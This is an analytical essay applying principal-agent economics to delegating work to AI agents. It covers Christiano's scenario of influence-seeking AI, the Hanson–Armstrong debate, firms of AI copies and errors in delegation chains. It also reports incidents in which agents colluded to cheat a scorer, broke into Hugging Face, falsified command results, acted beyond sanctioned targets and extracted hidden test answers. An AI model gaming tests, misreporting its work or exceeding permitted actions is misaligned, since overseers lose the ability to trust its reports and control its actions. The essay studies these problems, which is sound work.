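An agent that does care about later tasks fits the theorems better, but its good record is harder to interpret. Suppose it gains 1 from each future task that the firm gives it, and discounts each successive task by a further 1%. Its future work is then worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. If the firm would certainly detect cheating and never use the agent again, cheating benefits the agent only if it brings more than 99. A thousand honest repairs, each with a possible gain of 5 from cheating, don't show what the agent would do if it could gain 500, because a loyal agent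 and a purely calculating one would both have done all thousand honestly.

Honest mistakes raise a similar problem. Success at fixing crooked buttons and slow pages is weak evidence that an agent can move the whole customer database to a new server, because that job requires different skills. The firm can raise the stakes gradually, which gives it some experience at each level. For a calculating agent, this also increases the value of the work it would lose by cheating. But raising the stakes gradually doesn't help with a job that is far larger than anything before or after it. For that job, the firm would still have to rely on direct checks and restrictions, especially since some models behave differently when they appear to be under test.

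## More capable agents, copies and chains of delegation

A new version of a model is usually more skilled than the one it replaces, so it botches fewer repairs, which lowers the residual loss. But a more skilled agent can also find more ways to pass a test without doing the work, and people have more trouble following what it does. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which effect is larger.

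### Measurable goals and agents that seek influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, described in two parts how the agency cost could rise until people lost control of their society. He was not describing a single hostile system that takes everyone by surprise.

In the first part, AI systems become much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use this trial and error to learn how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies. Police, for example, might make citizens feel safer at first by preventing crime, and eventually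 by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

The more strategies an agent considers, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that scores well. Suppose one in 10,000 possible ways of closing bug reports scores well but does damage that the booking firm hasn't thought of, such as making the report form hard to find. An agent that considers 100 strategies has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of these, while an agent that considers 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Whether the agent uses such a strategy depends on its goals and on the firm's checks.

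People would notice some of the damage and improve their proxies. Christiano thinks this would work until improving the proxies also became too complicated for people, and they handed that job to AI systems with measurable goals of their own. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

The second part concerns systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well in order to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce one, but he worries because influence is useful for many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence by performing well.

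If people gave more responsibility to AI systems that seemed trustworthy, they would be rewarding systems for seeming trustworthy. Society might eventually depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less to gain from behaving well, and a war or a serious cyberattack could set off such a failure.

### Whether losses grow faster than the work

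The economist Robin Hanson objected that this story doesn't fit what economists know about agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argued that rents and losses plausibly grow in proportion to the work, so a principal who delegates twice as much gets about twice the value and loses about twice as much to agency problems. Economists have found that many things make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the resulting rents and losses are typically modest.

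Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter advisers, and Hanson suspected that the child does better. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied should have to argue for that view.

Much of the dispute comes down to how fast losses grow. Suppose the principal loses 5% of the first unit of delegated work. The table compares Hanson's assumption of proportional losses with losses that grow with the square of the work:

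| Value of delegated work | Net gain if losses are proportional | Net gain if losses grow with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 |
| 30 | 28.5 | −15 |

If losses grow with the square, the principal in the last row is worse off than she would be without any agents. But if she could see this table, she would stop at 10, where that column peaks. In a model where the principal knows what she stands to lose and can always keep the work herself, delegation can't leave her worse off. She would end up in the last row only if she failed to foresee the loss or couldn't refuse to delegate.

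Christiano raised the second possibility in his reply to Hanson. The young king suffers when a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, because to keep up he has to leave his own advisers more and more decisions on matters he can't understand. Christiano also pointed out that in the standard models, the principal and agent are both perfectly rational. He expected a gap in intelligence to have much the same effect as a gap in information.

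Hanson answered that only some information causes agency problems, such as information about the agent's effort or ability, and he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of it. He added that some models combine a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and that rents in those models are not hugely higher.

### Advisers who depose the king

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took the example of the child monarch literally and recalled Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in present-day Thailand, at ten, and his main administrator deposed him after 36 days.

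Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions that punish the worst abuses. In politics, where institutions are often weaker, advisers have taken everything. Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI systems. Armstrong doesn't think we can count on that, though he leaves it as a separate question.

A list of deposed monarchs can't show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because it omits the advisers who stayed loyal. As one reader replied to Armstrong, the useful comparison is between child and adult rulers. If advisers deposed both at the same rate, the child's disadvantage would seem to matter little. Armstrong noted that many adult emperors, kings and tsars had also been deposed. His examples do show that an agent can harm its principal by far more than the work is worth, a possibility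 most economic models exclude.

Another reader suggested that more capable agents might produce both bigger successes and more damaging failures. Hanson could then be right about the average outcome, and Christiano could be right to worry about the worst case.

### Why the existing models settle little

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the dispute and consulted several economists as well as Christiano and Hanson. Christiano told them he expected AI systems to collect ordinary rents, not unusually high ones. He thought the danger would come from what the systems later did with the wealth and influence they had accumulated. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People also care about their share of influence over the future, and that share could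 shrink even while their incomes rose.

Rents therefore don't capture everything that could go wrong. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends her pay on a gun and later shoots the principal. The shooting does enormous harm but doesn't increase her rent. Similarly, the booking firm could record a low agency cost on every repair while the agent's growing role in the company created a danger that the firm couldn't detect from any single repair.

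The size of the rents is uncertain. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, so they could grow as AI agents take on harder work. Competition reduces them, since a principal can auction a job among several agents and pick the one that demands the least. AI agents are easy to copy, so competition could be fierce, although copies that share a goal may have no reason to underbid one another. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably earn rents. They weakened this to "could" after Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, pointed to a standard model in which agents earn none.

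#### Actions nobody thought of

The most serious gap is that most principal–agent models assume the principal knows every action the agent might take, even if she can't see which one it takes. Carlier and Davidson discussed an example with the microeconomist Daniel Garrett, loosely based on one by Stuart Russell, in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide. She thinks the only way to do this is to capture and store the gas. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also remove the gas but indirectly kill everyone, she has unknowingly offered a reward for killing everyone.

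The same can happen on a smaller scale at the booking firm. Suppose the firm gains 200 from a repair if its engineers do the work, 700 if the agent makes a deep repair, and 300 if the agent applies a patch. The agent could also switch off the payment check that triggers the error reports, which would close the case but lose the firm 5,000 in unpaid bookings. The firm would forbid this if it knew the option existed. If it knows only about the deep repair and the patch, it delegates, because both are better than keeping the work, and so risks the loss.

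Garrett thinks economists may have given such cases little attention because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. He warned against inferring from this that the cases can't occur. A more elaborate model wouldn't help much, because it would have to assume which actions the principal has overlooked, and that is what people disagree about. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks simple terms in the system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions, but no model of incentives can establish whether those terms cover everything.

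#### Weak principals and fragile results

Economists have also rarely studied a principal who reasons less well than her agent. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did. According to the microeconomist Takuro Yamashita, nothing prevents economists from writing such models, but the questions they usually study don't require them. When they study how companies exploit their customers' mistakes, for instance, the company is the principal and the customer is the agent. This weakens Hanson's observation that the literature hasn't found smarter agents to be more problematic, because hardly anyone has studied agents who reason better than their principals.

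The results of these models also depend heavily on details. The freelance programmer earned no rent when she could buy the project, a rent of 5 when she had no money, and a rent of 80 when careless work usually succeeded too. Carlier and Davidson conclude that we can't say in general how large AI agency rents will be. And the models of limits on permitted actions assume that the agent can't get around the limits.

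Carlier and Davidson find it plausible that people could enforce contracts while AI systems are about as smart as humans. They add that if enforcement failed, people would promptly notice and stop using AI. That seems too optimistic, because the damage might appear years later, and a firm whose competitors kept using AI might feel unable to stop. Repeated dealings might not replace the courts either, because an agent powerful enough to resist the police would probably gain little from continuing to cooperate with people.

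#### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied in the comments on the review that he had never claimed the economic literature was strong evidence against Christiano, only that those who consider AI radically different should have to make the case. He wrote that critics can complain about unproven and sensitive assumptions in any field, so the complaint proves little. Real agency relations surely contain many actions the principal didn't foresee, he argued, and if models without such actions failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He also rejected the argument that such models would be too obvious to be useful, since supply and demand is an obvious model too.

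Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had spoken to expected to learn little from models of unforeseen actions. They also argued that a sudden and very large gap in intelligence would produce far more unforeseen actions than people are used to. Hanson's argument is strongest for cases like the booking firm today, which has backups and a vendor it can sue. It is weaker for an agent whose work nobody at the firm can follow, because people have seen few such cases with human agents.

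### Firms made of copies

Developers can copy AI agents as well as make them more capable, and some writers expect copying to abolish the principal–agent problem inside companies. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observes that large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but are harder to coordinate. Managers hide information, departments pursue their own aims, and employees spend time monitoring each other. These costs grow faster than the number of employees and eventually limit a company's size.

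Suppose every worker is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual work a person can, and each one tries to do what the chief executive wants. Dai argues that this would eliminate almost all coordination costs that come from differences in values. The workers could ask one another for information and trust the answers. Companies could then grow far beyond their present size. For efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and he worries that some governments might try this.

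In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025), a technology podcaster, imagines a Google whose 30,000 middle managers are all copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would share the central AI's goals and judgement, and would pass on what they learned with almost no misunderstanding. Patel writes that such a firm would have no principal–agent problem of the human kind among its workers. He is 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

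Dai assumes that the workers are already aligned with the chief executive. Copying spreads that alignment easily but can't create it. If the original's goal differs from the human principal's, the copies may cooperate perfectly in pursuing that goal instead of the principal's.

Differences among employees can protect an owner. Suppose ten people at the booking firm learn of a plan to overcharge customers against the owner's wishes, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling him. He has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If ten copies of one agent learn of the plan and all respond alike, his chance stays at 10%.

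Identical copies also don't necessarily have the same aims. If training has in effect taught each copy to get *its own* repair through the tests, two copies that need the same test server are in conflict. Copies that have worked for different customers also know different things. Dai considers the cost of passing on such information much smaller than the cost of conflicting values. This is plausible for software, although someone still has to recognise which information matters.

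Patel himself expects an "intensified" principal–agent problem, because the AI workers would know everything about the firm while its human shareholders would know as little as they do now. Suppose a company could earn 100, but its human employees lose 20 of that through internal conflicts and its chief executive diverts 5% of the rest, leaving the shareholders with 76. If copies ran the company without any internal loss, the shareholders would be better off only if the copies diverted less than 24%. Shareholders who understood almost nothing about the firm might have trouble telling whether the copies were diverting 10% or 30%.

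Patel thinks profits and losses would keep such firms in touch with reality. But Christiano expects proxies like profit to fail, because a capable enough firm could increase its profit by manipulating customers and regulators.

### Losses along a chain

An AI agent can delegate part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. Suppose the booking firm asks for a repair and says that nobody may restart the system on Friday night. A coordinating agent passes the request to a planning agent, which passes it to a coding agent, which passes it to the agent that installs the new version. If one of them leaves out the Friday rule, the last agent may restart the system that night, even if it has no goal of its own.

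If each handover independently ruins a task with probability p, and nobody repairs the damage later, the share of tasks that survive n handovers is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Handovers | Intact at 1% loss per handover | Intact at 0.1% loss per handover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

If each handover ruins 1% of tasks, about two tasks in five have gone wrong after 50 handovers. Keeping the total loss to 1% over the same chain would require each handover to ruin no more than about one task in 5,000. Agents that are ten times as reliable can work in chains about ten times as long with the same overall loss, so better agents reduce the loss only if their users don't lengthen the chains to match.

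The number of agents matters less than how the firm arranges them. If each agent passes work to ten others, three levels are enough to reach 1,000 workers, and each worker's task goes through only three handovers. If each handover has a 1% chance of failing, 97% of these tasks arrive intact, which is good enough for 1,000 separate repairs. But if the tasks are parts of one product and every handover has to succeed, the chance that all 1,110 succeed is about 1 in 70,000.

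Checks can limit how errors accumulate. If a reviewer after each of the 50 handovers finds and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per handover falls to 0.2%, and 90.5% of tasks finish without an error. At $6 per check, this costs $300 per task. A single check at the end that catches 80% of ruined tasks costs $6 and does slightly better, leaving an undetected error in only 7.9% of tasks. But it sends almost a third of all tasks back for repair, and a lost instruction may be harder to find after 50 agents have built on the mistake.

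These figures assume that errors are independent, but copies of one model are less likely to err independently. Suppose instead that every copy misreads the same kind of instruction, which occurs in 1% of tasks. Each handover still fails on 1% of tasks, but always on the same ones, so 99% of tasks get through all 50 handovers correctly.

A shared flaw is thus better than independent errors within a chain, but more dangerous across many users. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure each day. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each day, and almost never more than 30. If all the firms depend on the same flawed model and the same event triggers the flaw everywhere, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is the same in both cases. But when only ten firms fail, their customers can go to a competitor and engineers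 elsewhere can help with repairs, whereas nobody can step in if every firm has failed. Christiano's collapse is an extreme version of this simultaneous failure. An AI checker that shares the flaw would give no warning of it.

### Newer models that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

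According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent then concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had posted there, and together they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the results. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some had wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating.

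The agents were thus pursuing a proxy, a passing score, through actions that nobody had assigned. The incident also bears on the copying argument. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and the agents cooperated remarkably well, with some even ending their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. But they were cooperating on something OpenAI didn't want. They also didn't all act alike, since one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation*.

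Greenblatt notes that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents had deliberately falsified command results, though the ones the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators didn't run older models through the same test, so they can't show how much the models' greater ability contributed.

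The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later in July, after asking agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden file. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. It also gave them live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the real internet, according to its technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real harm. It was uncertain how far the agents recognised that their targets were real.

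In a more direct comparison between models in September, AISI (2026) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The result comes from staged exercises, so it doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to attempt it. Suppose two models each try a forbidden attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%. The newer model then completes an attack in 27% of runs, compared with 6% for the older one. Higher ability can therefore raise the principal's residual loss even if the agent's goals stay the same.

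In OpenAI's own evaluations, which included ordinary coding tasks, Astra had instead behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday software work and worse in a difficult attack exercise, where breaking the rules helps more. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to detect that it is being tested, limits its results. A firm estimating its own agency cost would have to consider which of these settings its work resembles.

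The incidents don't yet show a trend for AI agents in general. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) uses "overreach" for cases in which an agent knowingly goes beyond what its user intended. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But companies are also running far more agents on longer tasks, and more people are looking for misconduct. If incidents tripled while the number of tasks grew tenfold, the rate per task would have fallen by 70%. METR therefore wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

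AISI responded to its own incident by tightening the security of its tests, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the most serious attack. A developer that finds such behaviour before release can also hold the model back. Customers then bear no residual loss from the model's mistakes, but they go without the work it could have done.

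## Measuring what delegation costs

An incident report can show that an agent did something its principal didn't want, but not what the delegation cost her overall. The booking firm can add up what it spends on review and backups. To find its residual loss, it would also need to know what each repair would have been worth if the agent had chosen as the firm wished, which nobody can observe. Any figure for agency cost therefore depends on which hypothetical outcome the firm compares with the actual one.

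### Three baselines

Suppose the firm's owner can program and could do the repairs herself. She could also compare her agent with an imaginary one that has the same skill but is fully loyal, so that it needs no supervision. Or she could compare it with the best alternative she can actually get, which is a rival vendor's agent. All figures are averages per repair:

| Who does the repair | Value after defects | Fee or working time | Review and safeguards | Left for the owner | Cost of the current agent by this baseline |
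|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current agent | $190 | $20 | $10 | $160 | |
| The owner herself | $180 | $60 | $0 | $120 | −$40 |
| A loyal agent of equal skill | $198 | $20 | $0 | $178 | $18 |
| The rival vendor's agent | $187 | $15 | $10 | $162 | $2 |

The same agent costs her $18, $2 or minus $40 per repair, depending on the baseline. The last figure is negative because the agent works faster than she does and botches fewer repairs, which outweighs its occasional patches and the cost of supervising it. She can conclude from this figure that delegation pays, but it mixes the agent's skill with its loyalty. If she couldn't program at all, almost any agent would appear to cost nothing against this baseline.

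The loyal agent comes closest to Jensen and Meckling's definition. The $18 is $10 for review and safeguards plus $8 of residual loss. But nobody sells such an agent, so the $198 is a guess. The owner also has to decide what the loyal agent would know. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent acts on a vendor's web page that its principal never saw and would have rejected. If the loyal agent read the same page, it would make the same mistake, and the loss would disappear from the calculation.

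A rival vendor's agent is the right baseline for a purchasing decision, and buyers can at least observe its price and results. But if all vendors train their agents in similar ways and all the agents tend to choose quick patches, the measured agency cost will be near zero, however much buyers lose from those patches.

An upgrade can lower the agent's cost against one baseline and raise it against the other. Suppose a new version charges $10 instead of $20 but finds more ways to pass tests without a real repair, so the average value of its work falls to $188. A loyal agent with the same skill would produce $199. The owner now keeps $168. The agent's cost falls from −$40 to −$48 compared with doing the work herself, but rises from $18 to $21 compared with the loyal agent. She should buy the upgrade because it leaves her $8 better off, even though she loses $3 more to her agent's choices.

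### Firms run by their only owner

Corporate finance has the same difficulty, since nobody can observe how a company would have done under a manager who cared only about its shareholders. *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure* (Ang, Cole and Lin, 2000) substitutes real firms whose manager is the sole shareholder. Such a manager pays for every wasted dollar herself, so Jensen and Meckling's theory implies that her firm has no agency cost between shareholders and management.

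The study used two accounting ratios for 1,708 corporations from a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses. Operating expenses as a share of sales should rise if a manager spends the firm's money on perks. Sales per dollar of assets should fall if he neglects his work or buys things the firm doesn't need. The study measured agency cost as the difference between a firm's ratio and that of sole-owner firms. For instance, if sole-owner firms spent 45% of sales on operations and otherwise similar firms with a hired manager spent 50%, the implied agency cost at a hired-manager firm with $2 million in sales would be $100,000 a year.

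Ang and colleagues found significantly higher agency costs in firms run by an outsider. Costs were lower when the manager owned a larger share of the firm and higher when there were more shareholders who weren't managers. Monitoring by banks was also associated with lower costs, though less strongly.

This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what managers were thinking. But firms that hire outside managers may differ from owner-run firms in other ways, and a high expense ratio can also reflect a sensible advertising campaign. The zero case, a firm run by its sole owner, is also flawed. The owner may charge her car to the firm for tax reasons, which makes her expenses look too high and the hired manager's waste look too small. She may also be a worse manager than the professional she could have hired. The ratios would then understate the cost of his disloyalty because his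 skill offsets part of it, as with the agent that cost minus $40.

Gogineni, Linn and Yadav (2021) extended the comparison to more than 42,000 British firms in *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*. They also found that conflict between large and small owners made conflict between owners and managers more costly when both occurred in the same firm. They called these agency costs "implied", which fairly describes any figure obtained this way. In a related study of more than 250,000 firms, Linn and his co-authors again found that agency costs rise as firms move away from having a single owner and a single manager. Large listed companies have no sole owner, so researchers can only compare them with one another. *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* (2003) did this and found that managers who own more shares cause fewer losses there too.

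### Looking for an equivalent with AI

An AI version of this method needs cases where the agency cost is known to be zero. One candidate is a developer who uses AI only to complete lines as she types. She accepts or rejects each suggestion, so she delegates hardly any decisions. Researchers could compare her with developers who supervise an agent while it edits and with others who hand over whole tasks, as Ang and colleagues compared firms by the manager's ownership share. But as a developer hands over more decisions, she also gets much more computing work done, so the comparison would again fail to separate disloyalty from skill.

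A firm could get a better measure by assigning 200 similar repairs at random, half to its AI agent and half to its engineers, and comparing the results a year later. Random assignment keeps people from giving the AI the easy jobs. But the engineers are also agents of the firm, so the experiment compares two imperfect agents. It still can't separate the effects of the AI's goals from those of its skill.

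To approximate the loyal agent's choices, an expert could review a random sample of repairs along with the agent's logs. For each repair, she would estimate the best choice the agent could have made, given what it knew and could do, and how much value the firm lost because the agent chose differently. Experts would sometimes disagree, and an hour's review of each repair could easily cost more than the loss being measured. Ang and colleagues could take a manager's share of his firm from a survey, but there is no such source for an AI agent's loyalty.

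### What firms can count now

Without an observable baseline, firms count the parts of the cost that leave traces.

| Count | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Most of the monitoring cost | Defects the reviewer overlooked |
| Rework | Residual loss that somebody repaired | Flaws nobody found, and repairs by people outside the team |
| Reversals | Changes bad enough to undo | Poor changes that stay because other work now depends on them |
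| Incidents | Visible damage | Slow or unnoticed damage, and luck |

Review time is the easiest measure to misread. A fall from 20 minutes per repair to 10 may mean that the agent writes clearer code, or that the reviewer has stopped reading closely. Giving the agent more authority also reduces review time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats every permission as a way to adjust agency cost, where wider permissions lower the monitoring cost and raise the residual loss. A firm that records only review time would see the lower monitoring cost but miss the higher residual loss.

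Rework often falls on someone other than the person who delegated the work. In *The Illusion AI Productivity Gains*, Hardman cites a survey in which 40% of American workers said they had received polished but empty AI-generated work from a colleague in the past month. Early estimates put the rework at between 2 and 3.5 hours per incident. These figures are second-hand, and people are poor at recalling how they spent their time, but the attribution problem is real. If an employee saves an hour by using an agent and a colleague loses two hours fixing the result, the employee's own records show a gain.

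Reversals are objective and easy to count, but they happen only when somebody notices the fault. Reversals fell slightly at the company that He and colleagues studied, but people also reviewed a smaller share of its changes, so the fall is hard to interpret.

A firm can't use its computing bill to measure agency cost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) separates the resources an agent consumes, the money they cost and the risk the agent creates, and argues that none of these predicts the others. For example, a command that deletes the customer database takes only a few tokens. Bonding costs, such as the price of backups, are also hard to measure, because the firm might have kept backups anyway and it's unclear how much of their price to attribute to the agent.

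### From code written to software released

How much a firm seems to gain from delegation also depends on where in the production process it measures output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the estimated output of developers who use autocomplete, agents they supervise and agents that work alone, relative to no AI tools:

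| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report an increase of 180%, and one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the AI's output and this human work are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human work, and a high one that code could largely replace it.)

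In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by

[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. With θ at one half, 2.8 times as many commits would raise the next stage's output by 24%, and infinitely many would raise it by only 26%. People would in practice shift their time toward the bottleneck, which the formula ignores.

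The gap between 180% and 30% includes more than agency cost. Some of it is monitoring, because people have to review what agents write, but some is planning and coordination that even a perfectly loyal agent would leave to people. The number of releases also doesn't measure their quality, which Demirer and colleagues could judge only from ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not, and more of them failed to find even a modest audience. It is unclear from the data whether many of the additional apps are poor or users need longer to discover them.

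The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which would include much of the booking firm's maintenance. And the estimates cover a period when tools changed quickly. According to MIT Sloan's September summary of the paper, the researchers expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves.

### Successes that needed help

Tasks that count as successful can still require a lot of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analysed the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

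An intervention could be a one-line reminder or an afternoon of debugging. Suppose 100 such tasks would have taken people 600 hours, and 60 of them needed an intervention. At five minutes each, the interventions take five hours, or less than 1% of that time. At two hours each, they take 120 hours, or 20%. The cause matters too, because a researcher may intervene after changing her mind, which isn't the agent's fault. Turning OpenAI's figure into a monitoring cost would require the length of each intervention and the reason for it.

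An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 560 of 1,000 tasks clearly succeed, 140 clearly fail and 300 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work that is hardest to check, where the residual loss may be largest.

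### Three scores for one model

METR (2026) had to decide what counts as success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests.

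| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. They differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50%, based on only four tasks. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

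A principal who looks only at test results sees the 80%, while the work she wanted amounts to 20%. The difference roughly indicates how much she would lose by trusting the tests, though not in money. Neither number shows what a loyal agent of equal skill would achieve, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, part of the measured loss is specific to this test, and another principal might lose more or less.

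### Work that nobody checks

All these measurements come from work that a person or a system checked. A firm that stops checking because its agent seems reliable enough also stops producing the evidence for that judgement. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* models a simple version of this problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for reported success always reports success if nobody verifies the outcome. Its reports therefore contain no information.

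The firm's own accounts can mislead it in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent botches 5% of repairs at $400 each, and a $6 review catches 80% of the botched ones. Suppose the firm notices only one in five of the botched repairs that reach customers.

| Per 1,000 repairs | Every repair checked | No repair checked |
|---|---|---|
| Botched repairs caught in review | 40 | 0 |
| Botched repairs that reach customers | 10 | 50 |
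| Botched repairs the firm later notices | 2 | 10 |
| Cost in the firm's records | $6,800 | $4,000 |
| Actual cost | $10,000 | $20,000 |

When the firm stops checking, its recorded cost falls by 41% while the actual cost doubles. The number of botched repairs on record also falls, from 42 to 10, so the agent seems to have improved.

Checking only the repairs that look suspicious doesn't solve this, because the firm learns nothing about faults in work that looks fine. A random sample includes that work too. Checking 50 of the 1,000 repairs would cost $300 and should find about two botched ones. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%, so the firm still couldn't tell whether checking every repair would pay. Checking 500 would cost $3,000 and narrow the range to roughly 3% to 8%. Random sampling also can't reveal the kinds of defect that reviewers never catch.

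METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared cases in which Sol cheated or concealed what it had done, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection. An evaluator can test whether detection still works by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors catch.

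Simulations avoid missing data because the programmer knows every true outcome. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes that companies track a "gaming rate" among other measures. In its simulation, combining incentives with audits reduced this rate from 33.3% to 11.5%. A company with real agents can calculate the rate only for the work it verifies.

### Losses too rare for the record

A short record can also give the wrong average even if it is accurate about every task in it. In the earlier example, one task in 100,000 destroys a $5 million database, at an average cost of $50 per task. If ordinary defects and supervision cost another $10 per task, the true average is $60, but a record too short to include the loss of a database would show an average of about $10.

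If 100 firms each record 1,000 tasks, about 99 of them will see no such loss and conclude that delegation costs $10 per task. The remaining firm will estimate $5,010. The average of these estimates is right, but almost every firm puts the cost at a sixth of its true value. A clean record of 1,000 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 (the 3/n upper bound), which is far higher than the rate of this accident.

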